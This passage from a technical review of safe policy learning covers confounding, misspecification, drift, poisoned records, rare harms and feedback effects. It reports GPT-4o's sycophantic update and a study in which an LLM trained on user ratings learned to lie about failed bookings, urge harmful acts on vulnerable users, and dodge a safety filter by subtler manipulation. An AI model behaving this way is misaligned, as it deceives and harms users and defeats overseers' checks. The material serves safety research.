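Kallus and Zhou repair this by assuming a limit, Γ, on the strength of the hidden influence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A patient's true odds of treatment, given how that patient would fare under it, can differ from the odds estimated from the records by at most a factor of Γ. In the clinic, the chance of treatment estimated from the records is 50% for everyone. With Γ = 1.5, the true chance may be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so each weight may lie between 1.67 and 2.5 instead of exactly 2. This range just covers the true chances in the clinic, which run from 41% to 60%.

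The method then looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline. For Γ = 1.5, the drug's effect could be anything from 9 points worse to 30 points better, so the clinic keeps its current practice. But the clinic would still approve the drug if it assumed a Γ below about 1.25. The theorem also requires Γ to be large enough. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows.

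To choose Γ, an operator can leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds change. In the hormone data, omitting most variables changed the odds by a factor of no more than about 1.2, but omitting age had a much larger effect. The operator gets a sense of scale from this, but can't rule out an unrecorded factor as influential as age.

Kallus and Zhou tested the robust method by learning policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluating them on 13,594 participants in the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial treatment benefit whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, ordinary methods did harm, while the robust method improved on the baseline of treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the benefit was small, the robust method mostly avoided harm by falling back on the baseline. When the benefit was large, this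 tendency to fall back made it worse than the ordinary method.

Newer methods try to reduce this drawback. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives tighter worst-case bounds and reports better results than Kallus and Zhou's method in simulations with strong confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also optimises the worst-case gain over a chosen baseline. Both methods still assume a limit on the strength of confounding.

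Hidden confounding is much harder to handle in long interactions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes medical examples in which conclusions held at a Γ above 5 when hidden factors affected only one decision. When they could affect every decision, the range of possible values became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5. With two equally likely actions, an uncertainty of 1.5 in each of ten decisions compounds to a factor of about 58. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an operator who gets a wide range should collect data that resolve the confounding. A small randomised trial could do that, but more records of the same kind would not.

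### Rewards that do not fit the model

CLUCB, SEGE and the linear methods for stage-wise constraints all assume that expected rewards or costs are weighted sums of known features. If that assumption is false, the error carries over to their estimates for untried options.

The clinic that blends a new treatment with an existing one wants to keep side effects below 20%. Suppose the true rate is 10% plus 60% times the square of the new treatment's share, rather than a straight line. An 11% blend then causes side effects in 10.7% of patients. A straight line through that point and the existing treatment's 10% predicts 16.6% for the pure new treatment, but the true rate is 70%. A learner that raises the share gradually would collect data that contradict the line, but it would react late because it averages them with older data.

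Confidence intervals shrink as data accumulate whether or not the model is right, so they don't show when the model is wrong. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) therefore adds a term to the confidence radius, proportional to the model's error times the square root of the number of observations. This term offsets the usual shrinkage, so the interval for an option's reward never becomes narrower than the model's error allows.

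If the operator knows the maximum error, *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) corrects for it by widening each interval by that error times √d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and a maximum error of one percentage point, this adds about 3.2 points. In the running example, the default exceeds the required minimum by only 5 points, so most of the room for exploration would be gone. The paper concludes that no such improvement is possible if the maximum error is unknown.

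Misspecification also changes how regret grows. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a bound of the order

d√T + ε√d × T,

where ε is the largest error in any option's expected reward. The second term grows with every user. With ten features and ε = 0.01, it overtakes the first after about 100,000 users. The paper itself studies a milder case, in which the model is more accurate for options closer to the best one, and there the average regret per user can still shrink to zero. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends regret bounds to users whose circumstances depend on those of earlier users, but its bounds still include a penalty for misspecification.

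A linear model that is wrong about a single option can cause lasting losses. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved that any algorithm with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems has regret proportional to T, the number of rounds, on some problem where only one option departs from the model. Their proof starts with a linear problem that has about √T options. To keep its regret low, the algorithm must limit some of the poor options to a few tries each. The proof then changes the rewards of one of these options to make it the best, but leaves its features unchanged. The algorithm has too little data on that option to detect the difference, so it still rarely chooses it.

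For safety, underestimating an option's harm matters more than overestimating it. If an option is far more harmful than its features suggest, a stage-wise method may certify it as safe before anyone has received it, and the guarantee fails the first time the learner uses it. A lower limit on total reward is easier to protect. Garcelon and colleagues' budget test counts the rewards the learner actually received, so errors in the model don't affect its record of past losses, though they can still make its estimate for the next choice wrong.

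Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing the model first. For a model with d features, their algorithm samples d + 1 options, uses d of them to predict the last, and switches to ordinary UCB if the prediction is too far off. Switching slows learning, because regret over T users is then of order √(NT) for N options instead of d√T. With ten features, 10,000 options and a million users, regret is 100,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The test also works only if departures from the model are widespread. If one option in 1,000 departs from it, a sample of 11 has about a 1% chance of including one.

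### Conditions that change

Conservative bandits assume that the default's average reward is constant, and safety tests assume that future users will respond as past ones did. Changes in tastes, seasons or competitors can make either assumption false without any action by the learner.

If conditions can change in any way at all, past data say nothing about tomorrow, so every repair has to limit the change somehow. Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

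1. It reweights each past episode to estimate how the candidate and the baseline would each have performed at that time.
2. It fits a curve to each series of estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It measures the uncertainty by creating many alternative histories, in which it randomly flips the sign of each point's distance from the curve.
4. It releases the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's forecast.

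One experiment compared SPIN with a test that ignores drift, using a simulated recommender whose users' interests followed a seasonal cycle. Both tests were meant to release a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

| Speed of change | Violations, test that ignores drift | Violations, SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

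The ordinary test did worst when conditions changed slowly. Fast change made its estimates so noisy that it rarely approved anything, but under slow change they still looked precise. Operators who assume that conditions change too slowly to matter may therefore be in the most danger.

SPIN's policies improved on the baseline by about a quarter less than the ordinary test's policies in stable conditions, but by more than twice as much under slow change. Its guarantee is asymptotic, which may be why its violations slightly exceed 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that the learner's own actions cause, or sudden breaks, which a competitor's launch or a new law could bring about.

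### Corrupted records

A safety test also assumes that its records are genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) added fabricated records to 1,500 genuine ones in two simulations, a simple grid and a diabetes treatment. One version of the test approved a policy worse than the baseline after a single fabricated record, and another did so after 49, about 3% of the data.

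The version with more accurate estimates was more fragile because its lower bound was already close to the passing mark, so a small increase was enough for it to pass. Importance weighting makes such an increase possible because it can give one record the influence of many.

Ozisik and Thomas's worst case assumes an attacker who knows the test in detail, but ordinary faults can also produce false records. One fault they mention, a wrongly configured insulin pump, could generate 49 bad records in a morning. An online learner is especially exposed because anyone who can open an account can add to its data. Even small trials attract fraudulent participants, as happened in MiWaves.

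Panacea, a defence against corrupt records, caps the importance weights. The operator sets a limit on how many records could be corrupt and a tolerance for how much they can distort the result, and the algorithm calculates the cap from both. In one setting of the diabetes simulation, the cap raised the number of false records needed to get the worse policy approved from one to 65. It also shrinks the weights of genuine records, so good policies fail the test more often and the baseline stays in use. The guarantee holds only if the operator's limit on corrupt records is correct, and if the tolerance is set too high, the test is as fragile as it was without the cap.

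### A gap in the proof

The theorems discussed so far are correct but don't apply. A theorem can also be wrong, as with the limit of 2δ on repeated releases that Thomas later corrected.

The safety proof in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) rests on an assumption that fails even in very simple problems, as Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. The method limits how far a policy may move from the baseline where data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* repeated the safety claim, which rests on the same assumption.

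The proof assumes that the average uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones, where γ is the discount factor. If a state leads to n others with equal probability and the log contains N visits to it, each of the others has only about N/n visits. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits, so it grows by a factor of at least √n. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of about 1.05, but two successor states already give at least 1.41. On randomly generated problems with a discount factor above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues never found a baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

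They repaired the method by adding a condition. In every state, the new policy's choices must look at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the baseline is then at most

εG / (1 − γ),

where ε limits how far the policy may move from the baseline and G is the largest possible total reward. The proof also requires the recorded totals for each state and action to be independent, which overlapping stretches of one long record are not.

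Like SPIBB's bound, the repaired bound is of little use without a very large log. Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired method on a problem with 25 positions, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The baseline scored 29.5, and they set ε so the bound allowed a loss of 8. After 10,000 recorded steps, the average of the worst 1% of runs was 29.7, so the method barely changed anything. After a million steps, that average was 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper confidence bound.

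The flawed proof did not make the original method dangerous in these experiments. The method did slightly better than the repaired version, and the safest of its family was another variant with no proof. The flaw matters little to operators who chose the method for its test results, but it left those who relied on δ with no basis for that number.

### Harm too rare to appear in the data

A safety test for a serious harm needs enough data to detect it. Suppose nobody is harmed in n independent trials of a new policy. If the true probability of harm is p, a result this clean has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which for large n is about

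p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

An operator needs about 300,000 trials without a single case of harm to show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000. If the data come from a log in which only 5% of visits match the new policy, the operator needs about 6 million visits. One case of harm among the matching visits raises the number of matching visits needed from about 300,000 to about 474,000.

The normal approximation fails when no harm has been observed, because the observed variance is then zero and so is the upper bound, regardless of the number of trials. An operator who relies on it could certify a policy as harmless after ten users. Hoeffding's bound is too conservative and would require about 15 billion trials.

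Good policies often fail a test that allows no cases in 300,000 trials. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of producing at least one case.

The trials also have to test the same policy the operator wants to release, which is a problem for systems that keep changing. A service with 10,000 visits between releases would have to keep its policy unchanged for 30 release cycles to collect 300,000 trials. Cursor's Tab handles that many requests in about a minute, but this helps only if the harm is visible immediately. An operator can instead track a more common warning sign, such as near misses, but then has to assume a fixed relationship between the warning sign and the harm.

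### What monitoring can reveal

The most general check is to compare the predicted result with a live one. In the first example above, the lower bound calculated from the log was 0.52 for an option whose true success rate was 0.45. If a canary test shows that option to 1,000 randomly chosen users, about 450 will succeed, which is more than four standard errors below the minimum of 520 implied by the bound. The operator doesn't need to know whether wrong propensities, a confounder or false records caused the gap. But a test of this size can't reveal a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

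| Assumption | Signs an operator can look for | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct propensities | Weights that don't average 1, overall or within groups | Errors that cancel |
| Complete outcomes | Many visits without a recorded outcome | Whether the missing outcomes were worse |
| No confounding | None in the log; a randomised trial that contradicts it | The bias itself, however large the log |
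| Correct reward model | Predictions that miss for well-tested options | Errors for options nobody has tried |
| Stable conditions | Trends in past results, poor results after release | A sudden change after the test |
| Genuine records | A few records that dominate the estimate | False records that look like rare real events |
| Correct proof | Failures more frequent than δ in simulations | A gap that matters only in cases nobody simulated |
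| Enough data on rare harm | Fewer than 3/p relevant trials for a permitted rate p | The harm, until it happens |

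## What harm can a learner do while its guarantee holds?

A learner can do a good deal of harm while staying within its bound, even if the proof is sound and every assumption is true, including correct propensities and stable conditions. The bound limits only the quantity in its formula, averaged over the people its designers chose to include.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update had made the model sycophantic (overly flattering or agreeable) because the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

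OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

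The update then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update, giving the evaluations and A/B test more weight than the testers' impressions.

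The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Press accounts are less favorable to OpenAI. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the update and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release, whereas OpenAI's report says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both the press accounts and OpenAI's report, the update did well with users. In June 2026, 42 state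 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

A formal safety test on users' ratings would probably have passed this update too, since the ratings seem to have been genuine. Jackson and colleagues hope that users will expose a bad reward by complaining, but this also fails here, at least at first, because many users were pleased with what they got.

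### Harm aimed at a few people

The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner for everyone, which made the problem fairly easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated users that a model can also learn to misbehave only with the people who reward it for doing so.

The experimenters started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers, and the experimenters retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. The 128,000 starting prompts covered four situations: talking through a personal problem, booking a trip, deciding whether to try something harmful, and asking about politics.

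In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In those runs, bad behaviour could earn high ratings from every simulated user. That is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy runs with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

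If the operator limits only the average, allowing harmful answers in up to 5% of conversations, a model can harm every one of the 2% of users who are vulnerable and stay within the limit. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored the same as the original, probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

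No real people took part in this study, and the experimenters chose situations in which they expected harm to be rewarded. They concede that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. But the problem also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Five months later, the GPT-4o update showed that real users' ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, though it isn't evidence that models learn to target particular users.

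### What guardrails can and cannot catch

An operator can respond by measuring the harm and making it a guardrail metric. OpenAI did roughly this after the rollback, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These tests may well catch a similar update, and methods like SNPL can handle several guardrail metrics at once.

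But someone has to think of the harm first and find a way to measure it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this into a release test. So it missed a harm its staff had already discussed, and it would have been even less likely to catch one that nobody had thought of.

A learner can also shift from a harm that is measured to one that is often missed. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, the trained model then stopped lying about successful bookings. It instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. For example, the model would ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

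The experimenters also tried mixing in ordinary safety training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, but it did improve the benchmark scores. An operator relying on those scores would have thought the model was getting safer. It seems wise to keep some checks out of training and to read conversations with the kinds of users the model was trained on, though outside auditors usually don't have those conversations.

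### An average gain with losses inside it

Even a perfect measure of harm can mislead if the operator averages it over everyone. In the running example, the default succeeds for 50% of users. Suppose a new version succeeds for 52% of the majority, who make up 95% of users, but only 20% of the rest. The average is

0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 20% = 50.4%.

Among 100,000 users, the new version produces 1,900 more successes than the default for the majority and 1,500 fewer for the minority. That is a net gain of 400, so with enough data the new version passes a safety test against the default.

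Conservative bandits allow worse harm. With α = 0.1, a learner could give every tenth user nothing and everyone else the default, and still meet the 45% minimum. If those users always came from the same group, that group could go without service forever. A sensible learner would not aim for this outcome, because it is designed to increase reward, but the constraint would not prevent it.

Applying the limit to each group separately would prevent this harm, but the estimates for small groups would be less precise. In the earlier log of 10,000 visits, each visit had a 5% chance of showing the alternative. A group that makes up 5% of users accounts for about 500 of those visits, and about 25 of them showed the alternative. If 15 of the 25 succeeded, the estimate for the group is still 60%, but the lower bound from the normal approximation drops from 54% to 35%. The service would need about 20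 times as many visits to make the group's estimate as precise as the one for the whole population.

A separate exploration budget for this group would grow only when its own members arrive. The learner would have to serve about 180 visitors, nine of them from the group, before it could try a new option on a member of the group, compared with only nine visitors under a shared budget for the whole population.

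The operator also needs to know who is in the group. That may be possible when the group is defined by age or region, but the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were not labeled as vulnerable. The model inferred their vulnerability from the conversation.

### Who explores for whom?

Baek's warfarin study, described earlier, concerned how a learner divides the burden of exploration between groups. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) ask whether a minority can be worse off because the learner also serves a majority, even though one would expect more data to help everybody.

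Their counterexample is a navigation service for a town with two bridges:

- The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge.
- Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge.
- The remaining 5% of the minority can use either, so the learner has a real choice for only one driver in 400.

The learner is a version of UCB, so it favours options it has less data on. When it serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge and sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time to improve the learner's estimates. Had the learner served only the minority, it would have had a better estimate for the bottom bridge and sent them over the top one.

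In that case, the minority's regret stays below a constant when the learner serves only the minority, but grows in proportion to √T when it also serves the majority. If the bottom bridge is faster, the result reverses and the majority's presence helps. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the minority the better of these two outcomes, because an algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart well enough from the data.

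The proof sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million drivers. Only about 2,500 of them have a choice, so their total loss is small, at most 2.5 units of reward. The result is interesting because a few people bear the entire loss from learning, even though a single policy is best for everybody in this town and the groups therefore have no conflict of interest.

Baek points out that the majority harms the minority only in the early rounds. If the difference between the bridges stays fixed while the number of drivers grows, the majority can only help the minority in the long run. This doesn't help the early drivers, and the early phase can last a long time when the options are hard to tell apart.

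Diversity among users can also limit harm. Raghavan and colleagues assume that the features describing people's options vary a little at random. A greedy learner, which always picks whatever currently looks best, then gets enough information without exploring. Averaged over the learner's prior beliefs, its regret over T users is at most of order T^(1/3), or about 100 for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms. The majority's harmful effect on the minority also essentially disappears.

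A greedy learner never gives the current user an apparently worse option to benefit later users. But it can get stuck on a poor option when users are less varied. The bridge example has no such variation, because each driver's possible routes are fixed.

### Consent

The harms discussed so far are numerical losses. People may also object to being part of an experiment at all, however small the expected loss.

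In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics to systems that run their own experiments. Respect for persons protects users' autonomy, beneficence minimises their risk, and justice distributes the risk fairly. Conservative and stage-wise limits relate to beneficence, and limits for each group to justice. None of the theorems gives users a way to refuse. Bird and colleagues consider these questions urgent because such systems could come to affect transport and healthcare.

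*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* notes that research institutions must review the ethics and consent procedures of experiments on people, but companies do not have to meet the same standards.

Companies have a serious argument, made in an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone on a hunch that it works. People tend to see the risk in the experiment and overlook the risk in the untested policy. This argument seems right when the operator would have released one of the two options anyway. It is less convincing for an online learner that tries options no one would have released, like the three alternatives that succeed for only 40% of users.

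Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes research in which nearly 40% of people valued transparency most in experiments on social media, more than chose any other factor, including the impact of the intervention. A stage-wise limit would at least give operators a concrete figure to disclose, the cap on each person's expected loss, which a limit on the total does not provide. Asking for consent is harder when the learner keeps changing what it tries, because nobody can describe the experiment in advance.

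### A baseline that moves

Users can also change because of what the learner shows them, whereas the drift that SPIN is meant to forecast has outside causes.

Suppose exploration annoys people so much that their response rate to the default falls from 50% to 40%. The operator must choose which rate to use as the baseline, and either choice causes problems when α = 0.1.

If the operator uses the new level, the required minimum is 0.9 × 40% = 36%. A learner at 36% passes, although this is 28% below the service's starting level, because the minimum falls as the learner damages the default.

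If the operator keeps the old level, the minimum is still 45%. But the default now earns only 40%, so each time the learner shows it, the exploration budget shrinks by 0.05 instead of growing by 0.05. Conservative bandits rely on the default as a safe fallback, but here even showing only the default would use up a budget of 500 after 10,000 users, and the learner would then break the constraint.

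The operator can detect the change by keeping some users away from the learner altogether. If the default still works for 50% of them, the learner probably caused the drop among the others. An A/B test that reassigns everyone each week would miss the change, because both groups would include people put off by earlier exploration.

### Predictions that come true

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback mostly for predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

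Their simplest example is a biased coin, which is easy to recast as a loan. Suppose that, without any influence from the bank, 70% of one group of customers would repay and 30% of another. These rates are 0.2 above and below one half. The bank's model predicts a distance of θ from one half, and the prediction moves the actual distance by e × θ, so that it becomes

0.2 + e × θ.

With e = 0.2, a model trained on the original data predicts 0.2, and the actual distance becomes 0.24. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 0.24, then 0.248, and towards a limit of 0.2 / (1 − e) = 0.25. At that limit, the model predicts that 75% and 25% will repay, and exactly those shares do. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

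The stable model would pass any check of whether its predictions are accurate on average. But 25% of the weaker group now repay instead of 30%, and such a check can't show this because the 30% rate no longer appears in any current data.

A model with the smallest possible error would be worse, because it would exaggerate its predictions. Its prediction is 0.2 / (1 − 2e), or about 0.33, which corresponds to repayment rates of 83% and 17%. The actual rates become about 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions push customers' repayment rates further from one half, which makes their behaviour easier to predict and lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. So if the bank rewards accuracy alone, part of the reward comes from changing its customers' behaviour.

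Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

A newer result covers strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as a video's intrinsic quality. Let s be the watch time that comes from quality alone, f the predicted watch time, and k the strength of the model's influence, since the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Actual watch time is then s + k × f. Retraining with a penalty λ on large predictions gives

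next prediction = (s + k × f) / (1 + λ).

Suppose s = 4 minutes and k = 1.5. Starting from zero and without a penalty, the predictions run 4, 10, 19, 32.5 and keep growing. With a penalty of λ = 1, they run 2, 3.5, 4.6 and settle at 8. Hardt proves that the predictions converge whenever |k| is below 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty always makes them converge. We can also calculate k from two rounds of retraining. With the penalty, the second change in the prediction is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + λ gives k = 1.5. This calculation fails if outside conditions change between rounds.

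Convergence improves the model but doesn't necessarily benefit users. In the example, they end up watching for 16 minutes, but quality accounts for only four of them. Influence can also vary between videos. A better video might have s = 5 but be less affected by promotion, with k = 1. Its prediction would settle at 5, below the worse video's 8, so the platform would keep promoting the worse video more.

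### Changing what people want

Watch time is at least a fixed yardstick. It gets harder when the learner alters the preferences by which people judge it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift depending on what a recommender shows them. Some tastes make users more predictable and so easier to engage. The paper scores each recommender by engagement, by how much users would have liked the chosen items given their initial preferences, and by how much they would have liked them given the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

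| Recommender's goal | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that pursued long-term engagement got 31% more of it than the one that pursued immediate engagement. The change would have passed a safety test on engagement. But the recommender achieved this gain by steering users towards one narrow set of tastes, and its recommendations had become worthless by both of the other measures. Rewarding it for all three measures fixed this but lost about 30% of the engagement.

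An operator would have to estimate these scores before release, because nobody can observe preferences directly. The paper's method learns from past choices how preferences tend to change, then simulates users' reactions to a new recommender. It ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-term recommenders correctly, but the scores themselves were less reliable. It gave the unpenalised recommender a score of 1.28 by initial preferences when the true score was −0.08, so a guardrail requiring an estimated score above zero would have allowed its release.

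The simulation was designed to include an incentive for this behavior, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders do this. The method also requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences.

Choosing the standard for judging a learner is partly a moral question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds.

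Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him here, but it would also count against a system that helped somebody give up a harmful belief. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would have to keep him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of judging a system by a person's preferences before the change, after it, or some combination. All eight either reward undesirable influence in some cases or are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

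One of OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o episode was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people later regret. It could also strengthen the incentive in Bob's case, because a system can raise long-term satisfaction by making users easier to satisfy.

### Testing a policy that changes its surroundings

Logged data can mislead in the same way. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that receives a daily reward of 8 for walking or 10 for running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the reward for both walking and running from the next day on. An evaluation that treats this decline as unrelated to the robot's actions will recommend running every day, because running gives the higher reward on any given day. If each day of running cut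 later rewards by 1%, the total reward from running every day would fall behind the total from walking every day on day 48.

Ordinary reweighting doesn't solve this. If the log comes mostly from running, the logged rewards for walking decline, and a forecast based on that trend would wrongly predict that a robot that only walks will get steadily worse.

Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, therefore corrects the log twice. It first reweights past periods as SPIN does, then reweights again to estimate how the new policy's performance would have changed by the next period if that policy had been in use. In simulations modelled on real applications, OPEN often predicted future performance much better than earlier methods.

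It assumes that the way things change stays fixed, and that a policy's recent performance contains enough information to predict the next change. An operator should think hard about whether this is true. Two groups of users might both respond to the default 40% of the time, one because they are bored and the other because they no longer trust the service. They could react quite differently to the same new policy, and the operator could not tell the groups apart from the response rate alone.

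### Effects that spread between users

A group of users the learner never acts on can reveal a moving baseline, but the learner may still affect them indirectly, because they may know or compete with users it does act on.

Suppose an online marketplace shows half of its sellers more prominently. Their success rate rises from 50% to 55%, entirely at the expense of the other half, whose rate falls to 45%. The A/B test shows a gain of 10 percentage points, but giving every seller the same treatment produces no gain. A test can also miss a harm. If a new version lowers the success rate to 45% in both groups, for instance because its users spread false information to everyone else, the measured difference is zero and the version passes.

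Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the actions given to others. In *Learning to target with network interference*, Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses an action for each of d people in every round, when each person's outcome depends on the actions given to at most s people. A learner that looks only at the total reward can't take advantage of a small s. In the worst case, its regret is at least of order d^(3/2) × √T or d × T, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 people, regret can grow in proportion to time for about the first 10,000 rounds.

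A learner that records each person's outcome and knows who affects whom can achieve regret of order d√(sT). With s = 5, that is about 45 times lower once learning has started. If the learner doesn't know the network, Wang and colleagues offer a slower method that still improves on using totals when the population is large.

Some structure of this kind is essential because, as *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference (2024)* explains, the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of users. Even 30 users and two options give over a billion assignments. That paper also assumes that each user responds to only a few neighbours. In simulations from *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference (2026)*, a form of Thompson sampling had median regrets of 64 and 93 in two settings after 2,000 rounds, compared with 1,342 and 1,475 for the 2024 paper's method.

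Operators can also design the experiment to account for influence between users. In a switchback experiment, all users get the same option for a while, then all switch to another. Jia, Frazier and Kallus (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, show that this achieves the best possible order of expected regret, √T, but with high variance. A switchback also exposes the whole population to a bad option at once. Their alternative assigns options to clusters of nearby users, so that most of the influence stays within a cluster. Its expected regret is of the same order, and large deviations from it become less likely as the population grows.

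All these algorithms aim for low regret, which does not by itself keep anyone above a baseline. Wang and colleagues also assume that the effects of one round have largely faded before the next. A service whose users influence one another and change permanently would violate that assumption, and a group kept away from the learner would no longer show what those users were like before.

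## Can anything be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

Permanent changes are a problem for nearly all the theory so far, because it assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. In a bandit problem, every round starts afresh, so a bad choice lowers only that round's reward. An exploration budget lets good rounds offset bad ones. Reinforcement learning theorems usually assume that the process restarts after each episode or that the learner can always get back from any state it reaches.

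Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out a less visible form of the same assumption. Some theorems compare the learner only with the best any policy could do from the learner's current position. After the learner wrecks a machine, its regret stops growing, because no policy could do better with the wreck. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low across a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

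### Two options, one trap

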